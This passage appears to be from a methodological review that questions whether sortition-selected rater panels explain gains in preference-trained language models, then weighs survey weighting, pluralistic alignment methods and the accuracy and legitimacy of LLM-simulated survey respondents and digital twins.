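The comparison used the 75-clause constitution that Huang and colleagues had collected from the American public. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each clause, or 3,000 in all, and every model answered them. GPT-5.2 then ranked the answers to each question from best to worst five times, with the answers shuffled before each ranking. A model's Borda score is its average number of points per ranking, with four points for first place and none for last, so an average model scores 2.

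| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Average uses of each comparison | Score, 1 billion | Score, 3 billion | Score, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 20 | 2.328 | 2.393 | 2.459 |
| US-representative sample | 230 | 9,541 | 12 | 2.171 | 2.151 | 2.118 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.880 | 1.882 | 2.006 |
| All raters | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.842 | 1.837 | 1.930 |
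| No training | – | – | – | 1.779 | 1.737 | 1.488 |

Among the models with 8 billion parameters, GPT-5.2 ranked the Hard Panel model above the all-rater model in 61.8 per cent of comparisons and above the US-representative model in 57.6 per cent. It ranked the Soft Panel model above the all-rater model in 52.0 per cent. Five other ways of combining the rankings gave the same order, though they all used the same answers from the same five models.

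The judge was fairly consistent. Any two of its rankings of the same answers put about 89 per cent of pairs in the same order, and it ranked the longer answer higher only 53.7 per cent of the time. Sana and colleagues concluded that choosing a representative group of raters produces models that better reflect the public's values.

### Why representation doesn't explain the main result

The proof casts doubt on that conclusion. Averaged over the lottery, each rater has the same influence under the Soft Panel as under the Hard Panel. Because every possible panel meets the quotas, the Soft Panel's weighted mixture of raters meets them too. The two methods are therefore about equally representative on the recorded features, yet the Hard Panel model scored 0.453 points more than the Soft Panel model. That gap is about six times the Soft Panel model's 0.076-point lead over the model trained on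 all raters.

The Soft Panel isn't less precise either. Its effective sample size, from the formula in the previous section, is k² ÷ (sum of πᵢ²). A probability cannot exceed 1, so πᵢ² is never more than πᵢ. The πᵢ sum to k, so the denominator is at most k. The effective sample size is therefore at least k, or 145 people, and it is larger unless the lottery has only one possible panel.

Sana and colleagues suggest two reasons why the Hard Panel did better than the US-representative sample. Leximin keeps people with rare combinations of features from being almost certain to be left out, and it gives people with identical features the same chance of selection. But the Soft Panel uses the same lottery and has both properties, so these properties can't explain why it did worse than the Hard Panel or the US-representative sample.

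One possible explanation is a lucky draw. On a question that divides the pool evenly, a panel of 145 will typically be about 4 percentage points off an even split. Small groups of PRISM raters can also disagree about which model is best. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, the groups' collective preference was spread fairly evenly over the top ten models. Sana and colleagues drew one panel and appear to have used it for all three model sizes, so the agreement between sizes doesn't rule out luck.

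The amount of data is another possible explanation. Among the trained models, those with fewer comparisons scored higher. Every model received 3,538 updates, enough to go through the full dataset twice, so the Hard Panel model was trained on each of its comparisons about 20 times. Repetition can make a model fit its examples much more closely. Since the models started with no training in conversation, repetition may have taught them to give clearer answers, which a judge could prefer regardless of the values expressed.

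Results from the smallest models give this explanation some support. At 1 billion parameters, training on all raters improved the score by only 0.063 over no training, while training on the Hard Panel improved it by a further 0.486. A difference in how the models learned from small and large datasets seems more likely to explain this gap than the choice of raters, which would have to matter almost eight times as much as whether the model had any training.

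Sana and colleagues tested a related possibility, that the models with less data had simply changed more. The total change in the parameters, relative to their original size, was 0.240 per cent for all raters, 0.235 for the Soft Panel, 0.275 for the Hard Panel and 0.291 for the US-representative sample. They then retrained the last two with fewer updates, 2,200 and 2,100, so that all four changed by about the same amount. The order stayed the same, and the Hard Panel's lead over all raters fell only from 0.529 to 0.497.

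That is good evidence that the size of the change wasn't responsible. It doesn't rule out repetition, because even with 2,200 updates the Hard Panel model was trained on each comparison about 12 times, compared with two for the all-rater model. Two models can also change by the same amount in different directions. A lucky draw also remains possible, since the retrained model used the same panel and would have benefited just as much.

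Sana and colleagues report that the advantage of panels grows with model size, but it grew consistently only for the Soft Panel, whose lead over all raters rose from 0.038 to 0.045 to 0.076. The Hard Panel's lead rose from 0.486 to 0.556, then fell to 0.529 with the largest model. That model also came from a different Llama release, so size was not the only thing that changed.

### Problems with the other comparisons

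The Soft Panel's small advantage over the all-rater model may not come from the lottery. The all-rater model appears to have been trained on every comparison equally, which gives more influence to people who made more of them. The Soft Panel gives each person's comparisons the same total weight before applying the selection probabilities. Either the equal weighting or the selection probabilities could therefore explain why it won 52.0 per cent of comparisons against the all-rater model. Training a model on all raters with equal weight per person would separate the two effects.

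The published margins of error understate the real uncertainty. The 95 per cent interval for the Hard Panel's 61.8 per cent runs from 60.2 to 63.4, and the one for the Soft Panel's 52.0 per cent runs from 50.6 to 53.4. Sana and colleagues calculated these intervals by resampling the judge's results, which shows how much the figures might change with other questions or rankings. The intervals don't account for a different panel or for random differences between training runs on the same data.

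The Hard Panel was also less American than its quotas suggest. Only 56 of its 145 members belonged to PRISM's US study group, while 27 were from the British group and 62 from elsewhere. Sana and colleagues included raters from outside the US group to have enough people to meet the quotas. A British Christian could therefore fill a seat meant to represent American Christians, although British and American Christians may want quite different things from a chatbot.

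This makes the Hard Panel's win over the US-representative sample harder to interpret. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), that sample began with 300 people, matched to the census only on age, gender and ethnicity. The Hard Panel may have benefited from its longer list of quotas, which included religion. But if the result depended on representing Americans, the other sample should also have benefited from being recruited in the United States, especially since the test was a constitution written by Americans.

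GPT-5.2 ranked the answers from best to worst. No people judged them, a limitation that Sana and colleagues acknowledge. People often see no difference between models on questions of values. When Petrova and colleagues asked people to compare models on trust, ethics and safety, 65 per cent of the judgments were ties, compared with 10 per cent when people chose an overall winner. Some of the Hard Panel's wins may therefore reflect differences that the public wouldn't notice.

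A single score can also hide losses for some people. Average satisfaction seemed to do this in Kirk and colleagues' experiment when all-white groups chose the model. In a proper test of representation, people from different groups would judge the trained models, and researchers would report each group's results as well as a census-weighted average.

### The control that is missing

The most useful next experiment would repeat the lottery. Researchers could draw 20 panels from Leximin's lottery and 20 groups of 145 raters completely at random from the same pool. They would train one model on each panel or group's preferences, using the same number of comparisons and updates, and have the same judge score all 40 models.

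If the random groups did as well as the panels on average, the Hard Panel's advantage would come from using a small dataset rather than from the quotas. If the panels did better, the quotas would have helped. A wide spread among the panels would mean that luck could have produced the original result. The researchers could also draw 5,737 comparisons from the whole pool, using the Soft Panel's weights, to test whether it matters that the comparisons come from only 145 people.

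Drawing 20 panels and 20 random groups would make the comparison much more precise. If the scores of models trained on different panels have a standard deviation of 0.15, the difference between one panel and one random group would have a standard error of 0.21, but the difference between two averages of 20 would have a standard error of 0.05. The experiment needn't be expensive, because it could use the 1-billion-parameter model, which gave the same order.

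*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* did hold the amount of data constant, and found smaller effects. It trained seven models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups, then scored their answers with another AI model. Training on women's ratings instead of men's reduced toxicity by 3.5 percentage points. Answers scored 4.9 points higher on emotional awareness after training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives', and 4.6 points higher with white people's ratings instead of Black people's. Each effect appeared only on the quality the raters had judged.

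The choice of raters matters, but these comparisons replaced one group entirely with another, and correcting a skewed pool is a much smaller change. If the effect is proportional to the mixture, reducing the share of men from 60 to 50 per cent would lower toxicity by about 0.35 points, a tenth of the effect of replacing the whole group. Toxicity and Borda scores are on different scales, so the figures can't be compared directly, but they give little reason to expect a large gain from quotas alone.

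Zhang and colleagues found that the answers in PRISM are too alike to teach models some common values. This limits the gain further, so giving a religious rater twice the weight may achieve little.

### The later version

Sana and colleagues' work reappeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning under a new title, *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*. The abstract more cautiously describes correcting the mix of raters by sortition as "useful but dataset-dependent". The Hard Panel still does best on PRISM, but the Soft Panel is more competitive on a second dataset because choosing a panel there discards much higher-quality data.

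This fits the view that the Hard Panel's lead on PRISM was not due to representation. The two methods have the same average mixture of raters in any dataset, so something else about the data must explain any change in their relative performance. The new version also tests other weighting formulas and panel sizes. Comparing panel sizes could show whether smaller datasets do better, but the abstract mentions neither repeated draws nor random groups of the same size. There seems to be no independent replication yet.

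### Weighting raters without a lottery

Developers can calculate weights without a lottery. The usual survey method, post-stratification, divides a group's share of the population by its share of the sample. In the earlier pool of 300 graduates and 100 non-graduates, this gives weights of 0.67 and 2, the same one-to-three ratio as the selection probabilities in a lottery with 20 seats for each group. With a single feature and exact quotas, Soft Panel weights are therefore ordinary survey weights. A Soft Panel uses ratings from all 400 people, whereas a Hard Panel would use ratings from only 40.

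Pollsters often use raking to match a sample to the population on several features. They adjust the weights until the sample matches on sex, then on age, which slightly upsets the balance on sex, and repeat until every feature matches. Raking is much simpler than Leximin and, when it succeeds, meets the targets exactly. But it doesn't limit individual weights, so it can give one unusual person a great deal of influence. The lottery limits each rater's weight to at most 1/k of the total, because no selection probability can exceed 1.

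Either method is limited by how well the features predict preferences. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) cites a Korean simulation of election polls in which weighting by region, sex and age barely reduced the bias. Demographics also explained little of the variation in the harm ratings that Saakyan and colleagues analysed.

Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested survey weights in a better-controlled experiment in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*. They simulated two equally common types of rater, one less likely to call a tweet offensive. An unbalanced dataset had six labels per tweet from this less sensitive type and three from the other. Their method, PAIR, duplicated the three labels from the more sensitive type to restore the balance. They trained each model five times with different random starting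 points and included a second unbalanced dataset with as many labels as the balanced one.

Models trained on the duplicated labels predicted the share of people who would find a tweet offensive about as well as models trained on labels from a balanced group of raters, and better than models trained on the unbalanced data. Accuracy at classifying tweets as offensive or not hardly changed. If 60 per cent of people find a tweet offensive and a model predicts 52 per cent, it classifies the tweet correctly but underestimates how many people object. For hate speech, which was rarer, duplication helped only on tweets that divided the raters. The simulation made the two types differ in a known way, so it couldn't test whether real raters resemble the people they stand for.

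### Beyond a weighted average

Even with perfectly representative weights, standard training can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little, as *The Sign Estimator* describes. Suppose that 70 people each choose answer A over B three times out of four, and 30 people each choose B 99 times out of 100. A wins 52.8 per cent of all the choices, so training on the pooled comparisons favours A. But the usual model of choice treats more consistent choices as evidence of a stronger preference, measured by the logarithm of the odds. On that scale, each of the 70 prefers A by 1.10 and each of the 30 prefers B by 4.60, so the average favours B by 0.61.

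If a model learns to give the more popular answer, a minority can lose every time, even when the panel is representative. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* proposes learning different patterns of preference separately instead of averaging them. MaxMin-RLHF trains a scoring model for each group and improves the result for whichever group is worst off. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz found that MaxMin-RLHF performs poorly when the worst-off group is a minority. Their method instead learns what the groups' preferences have in common.

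Some methods give each person an explicit weight. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) maximise the weighted total of everyone's welfare, with optional limits on how much any person or group may lose. They also study random dictatorship, which follows the preferences of one person picked at random. This is in effect a lottery for a panel of one, and nobody can gain by misreporting what they want.

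Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can give each person the welfare they would get on average from this lottery, or come as close to it as desired. This result is stronger than the one for the Soft Panel because it concerns people's welfare and not just the training loss. The proof assumes that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of known features of the answers, which may not be true of real preferences.

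*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) describes a method that combines raters' preferences when someone uses the model, rather than during training. Each rater is represented by a small scoring model built from a few shared components. When a user asks a question, the language model writes several answers, a "jury" of these scoring models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Developers can change the jury without retraining the language model, and could use quotas and a lottery to choose it. Freedman drew jurors at random, with equal numbers from each historical period, but the raters were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method represents living people.

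Other researchers use no demographic data. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, infer the mixture of opinions from the comparisons and aim to give each opinion influence in proportion to its support. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, learn a set of scoring functions that disagree as often as the raters do. If 60 per cent of raters prefer one answer, functions with about 60 per cent of the total weight should prefer it. Both methods could preserve disagreements that no quota covers, but they reproduce the opinions of whoever supplied the ratings, so a developer would still need a representative group of raters, or weights to correct an unrepresentative one.

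## Using language models to stand in for missing people

Quotas and weights can only change the influence of people who answered. Simulated respondents, which are language models that answer in someone's place, can supply answers for people who never replied. Researchers and companies have proposed using them to fill gaps in a sample, test questions before real people see them, and speak for people absent from a discussion.

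### Three ways to simulate a person

The cheapest method is to give a language model a demographic profile, such as a 62-year-old Republican woman from Ohio, and ask it a survey question. Bisbee's *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data* describes an early test in which ChatGPT adopted profiles like this and rated feelings towards social and political groups. The method appeals to organisers with gaps to fill because they can write a profile for a person who ignored the invitation.

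A digital twin is a language model that imitates one real person. Before each question, the model receives a long interview with that person or hundreds of their survey answers. In principle, a twin could stand in for a panel member who falls ill, or answer new questions without another round of interviews.

Developers can also train a model on many people's answers. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) describes training two open models on about 2.9 million responses from more than 400,000 participants in social science studies. When predicting the results of new experiments, the models made errors 26 and 30 per cent smaller than those of GPT-4o, a general-purpose model. This kind of training suits advance testing, which aims to learn how people in general will react.

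### How accurate the simulations are

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024, since updated with newer models) compared all three methods on the same 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked to each person for about two hours, and the participants then completed surveys and experiments. The task was to predict each person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. When participants answered the questions again two weeks later, they gave the same answer 79.5 per cent of the time, which is a realistic target for a simulation.

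| Method | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Always giving the sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Demographic profile | 60.4% |
| Twin from the interview | 69.4% |
| Twin from the interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| Model trained on other participants, given a demographic profile | 62.2% |
| Model trained on other participants, given the interview and surveys | 75.2% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% |

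Predicting answers from the demographic profile was barely better than ignoring who the person was. Twins built from both sources closed about two-thirds of the gap between guessing the most common answer and retesting the person. Training also helped, mainly when the model had the person's own record.

These twins had an advantage because the surveys they were given included each person's answers to other questions from the same General Social Survey. The twins predicted choices in games played for real money no better than demographic profiles did. Several of the researchers co-founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations.

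Digital twins did much worse on unfamiliar questions. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) is a public dataset in which over 2,000 Americans each answered more than 500 questions. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that twins built from it initially reached 71.7 per cent accuracy. That was about 88 per cent of the accuracy for people who were retested, which implies a human figure of about 82 per cent. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues then invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as their attitudes to hiring algorithms.

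Peng and colleagues scored accuracy as 1 minus the average gap between the person's answer and the twin's, as a fraction of the scale. The twins scored 0.748, demographic profiles 0.746 and a model given no information about the person 0.734. Random answers scored 0.629, so a high score on this measure is easy to get. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' averaged only 0.20, though this was higher than the 0.145 for demographic profiles. On average, the twins' mean answer was about a third of a standard deviation from the human mean, which Peng and colleagues point out is similar to the error from a random sample of about ten people.

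The two studies used different models and measures, but the twins still did poorly when Peng and colleagues tried newer models. The novelty of the questions probably matters more. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns describe experiments by the survey firm Verasight in which one system came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports a typical error of 8.3 points for synthetic data in 14 races, against 6.4 for polling averages. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so its commercial interest is the opposite of Simile's. But an election is a good test because the result couldn't have been in the training data.

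A citizens' assembly usually considers proposals that no pollster has asked about, so Peng and colleagues' results are the better guide to how a twin would perform in one.

### Typical errors

Simulated people's answers vary too little. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the twins' answers varied less than the humans' on 154 of the 164 outcomes. In Park and colleagues' data, the standard deviation of answers simulated from demographic profiles was 70 per cent of the human figure, and richer records raised it to 87 per cent. A Pew Research Center test had similar results. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that simulated respondents made some answers look nearly universal and exaggerated the differences between demographic groups.

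Stereotyping produces that combination. If 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of another support a policy, a model that gives everyone their group's most likely answer will put support at 100 per cent in the first group and zero in the second. Park and colleagues found that the average correlation between people's attitudes and their political ideology was 0.26. It rose to 0.57 when a model was given demographic profiles, and to 0.38 when it was given interviews and surveys.

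Some errors are systematic. Peng and colleagues' twins gave answers that were more accepting of algorithmic hiring than those of the people they imitated, and rated targeted advertising as less intrusive. They also tended to answer factual questions correctly when people got them wrong. Simulated members of a panel on AI might therefore give answers that are too well informed and too positive about the technology.

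Small changes to the prompt can also affect the results. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the same facts about 200 people in 100 different orders. Estimated support for individual policies varied by 6 to 20 percentage points. For one question on abortion, it ranged from 21 to 41 per cent. GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model, and newer ones may vary less, but anyone using a simulation should repeat this test.

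### Weakest for the people who are missing

An accurate twin needs a long record from the person it imitates, and someone who ignored the invitation has usually not supplied one. Organisers then have only a demographic profile to work from, and that method did barely better than always guessing the most common answer. A profile also leaves out the reasons people stay away, such as distrust of the government.

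Training on other people's answers doesn't solve this, because the same groups tend to be scarce in the training data. Park and colleagues paid participants $60 and set a quota on education, yet people without a high-school diploma made up 2.3 per cent of their sample (about 24 people) instead of the intended 10.6 per cent (about 112).

In tests by Shor and colleagues across 30 policy issues, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80 per cent of the time about whether a majority of the public supported a policy. For Black Republicans, it was right 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance. The survey included only 121 Black Republicans, but sampling error of about 5 points can't explain the model's average error of 27 points. The rarity of Black Republicans doesn't fully explain it either, since the average error for all Republicans was slightly larger. Newer systems still have this weakness. Smith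 (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, reports that digital twins were especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults.

More detailed records can make accuracy less uneven across groups. Park and colleagues found a gap of 6.9 percentage points in accuracy between the best- and worst-predicted education groups when the model used demographic profiles. The gap fell to 2.7 points when it used interviews and surveys, which is less than the 3.5-point gap in how consistently the groups repeated their own answers when asked again. This is encouraging for simulating panel members who drop out after a long interview, but it doesn't help with people who never agreed to one.

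### Correcting simulated answers with real ones

Researchers can use a biased model safely if they also question a random sample of real people. The method, called prediction-powered inference, measures the model's average error in the sample and subtracts it from the model's estimate for everyone. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, write the estimator as:

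estimate = average prediction for everyone on a large list + average of (real answer − prediction) in the real sample

Suppose a council wants to know how many of its 100,000 residents think a person should review every automated decision. A model predicts an answer for each resident from the population register, and 70 per cent of its answers are in favour. The council then asks 400 residents chosen at random. Of these, 58 per cent are in favour, but the model had predicted 69 per cent for the same 400. The estimate is

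70 + (58 − 69) = 59 per cent.

The model overestimated support by 11 points, and the correction removes that error. The model then changes the estimate by one point, because it predicted slightly less support in the sample than among residents as a whole. This suggests that the draw happened to include too many people likely to be opposed.

The method makes estimates more precise. If the predictions are well scaled and explain a share R² of the variation in people's answers, a real sample of n people gives about the same precision as n/(1 − R²) people would without the predictions. With an R² of 0.1, the 400 residents would give the precision of 444. Wei and Zhu tested the method on 83 outcomes from two large American surveys. The best language models increased the effective sample size by less than 3 per cent on average, which for the council is like interviewing about 11 more people. Conventional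 machine learning, trained on survey answers, increased it by about 7 to 12 per cent.

Language models are more useful when a question is new and there are few answers to train on. Wei and Zhu found that GPT-5-mini predicted self-rated health about as well as a conventional model trained on roughly 1,000 people. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) reports that as few as 100 real responses could bring the bias in simulated estimates below 5 per cent. However, random error is still large with only 100 people.

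The correction works only if the real sample represents the population. Suppose half the residents trust the council, and 66 per cent of them favour human review, compared with 50 per cent of the rest. True support is 58 per cent. If those who trust it are three times as likely to answer, support in the real sample will be 62 per cent, and the correction will move the estimate towards that figure however good the model is. Wei and Zhu state that the method can't fix this kind of nonresponse by itself.

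The correction also does little for a small group. If only four of the 400 people belong to the group, the standard error of its correction could be about 25 points. Applying the overall correction of 11 points instead could make the group's estimate less accurate, because the model may have been right about that group and wrong about everyone else.

### Whether a simulation should have a seat

In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained language models to represent individuals in a task where people look for a statement they can all support. They judged a representative by whether the group reached the same outcome as it would have with the real person, and concluded that training such representatives is feasible. However, their test can miss errors about minorities. For example, if 30 of 40 members support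 a proposal, a simulation could vote the wrong way for any one member without changing a majority decision.

In a close vote, simulated votes could decide the outcome. In Snohomish County, one proposal fell about one vote short after 11 of the 40 members had left. With all 40 voting, it would have needed nine of those 11 votes. If each missing member had a 70 per cent chance of supporting it, the chance of getting at least nine votes from them would have been about 31 per cent. A model that gave each person's most likely answer would have cast all 11 votes in favour, and the proposal would have passed.

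Better predictions would fix that example but not the objections about legitimacy. A simulated person hasn't agreed to serve. Park and colleagues' participants consented to academic use of their data, not to letting a model vote for them, and a demographic profile doesn't correspond to a real person who could consent. A twin also doesn't change its mind as a person does. It can produce a new answer after reading an argument, but a survey retest can't show whether the argument would have persuaded its human counterpart. Members of a real panel, by contrast, have to live under the policy they recommend. Other citizens can't vote them out, as Lafont points out, but can ask them to explain their votes.

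With simulations, organisers would also regain some of the discretion that a lottery removes. Whoever picks the model and writes the profiles could try several versions and keep the one whose opinions suited them best. Pew rules out synthetic opinion even in its polls. "Real people, not machines, answer our surveys," writes Deane (2026) in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*.

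Simulations could still inform a panel without having a vote. Fulay and Roy (2025), in *The Empty Chair*, tried this with 19 students at a three-day assembly on making their campus more sustainable. The students were volunteers who already cared about the subject. During a one-hour session, a tool transcribed their discussions, suggested who was missing and wrote objections from those people's points of view. Several of the invented characters owned small businesses near the campus. The students discussed the owners' worries about cost and asked an expert panel about small businesses.

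The students said the tool prompted discussion of perspectives they had missed, though some found its questions too general. One warned that it might silence diverse voices by "acting as a poor substitute" for actually bringing them in. Fulay and Roy recommend presenting such a tool as a way to start discussion, not as the voice of a person or community. They evaluated the tool by asking the students and facilitators, so the results don't show whether real shopkeepers would have raised the same objections.

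Organisers could also use simulations to test materials before an assembly, such as two versions of an invitation letter. In Park and colleagues' five experiments, the twins were good at predicting which effects would be larger, but typically exaggerated their size about fivefold. The sample needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of the effect's size, so an organiser who relied on the twins to plan a real trial could recruit only about one twenty-fourth of the people needed. A simulation could still help organisers discard a confusing letter before the trial.

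In a discussion, a simulated objection is most useful as a reason to find someone who can confirm or correct it. If a language model generates the objection that a recycling rule would ruin small cafés, the organisers can invite a café owner to the next session.
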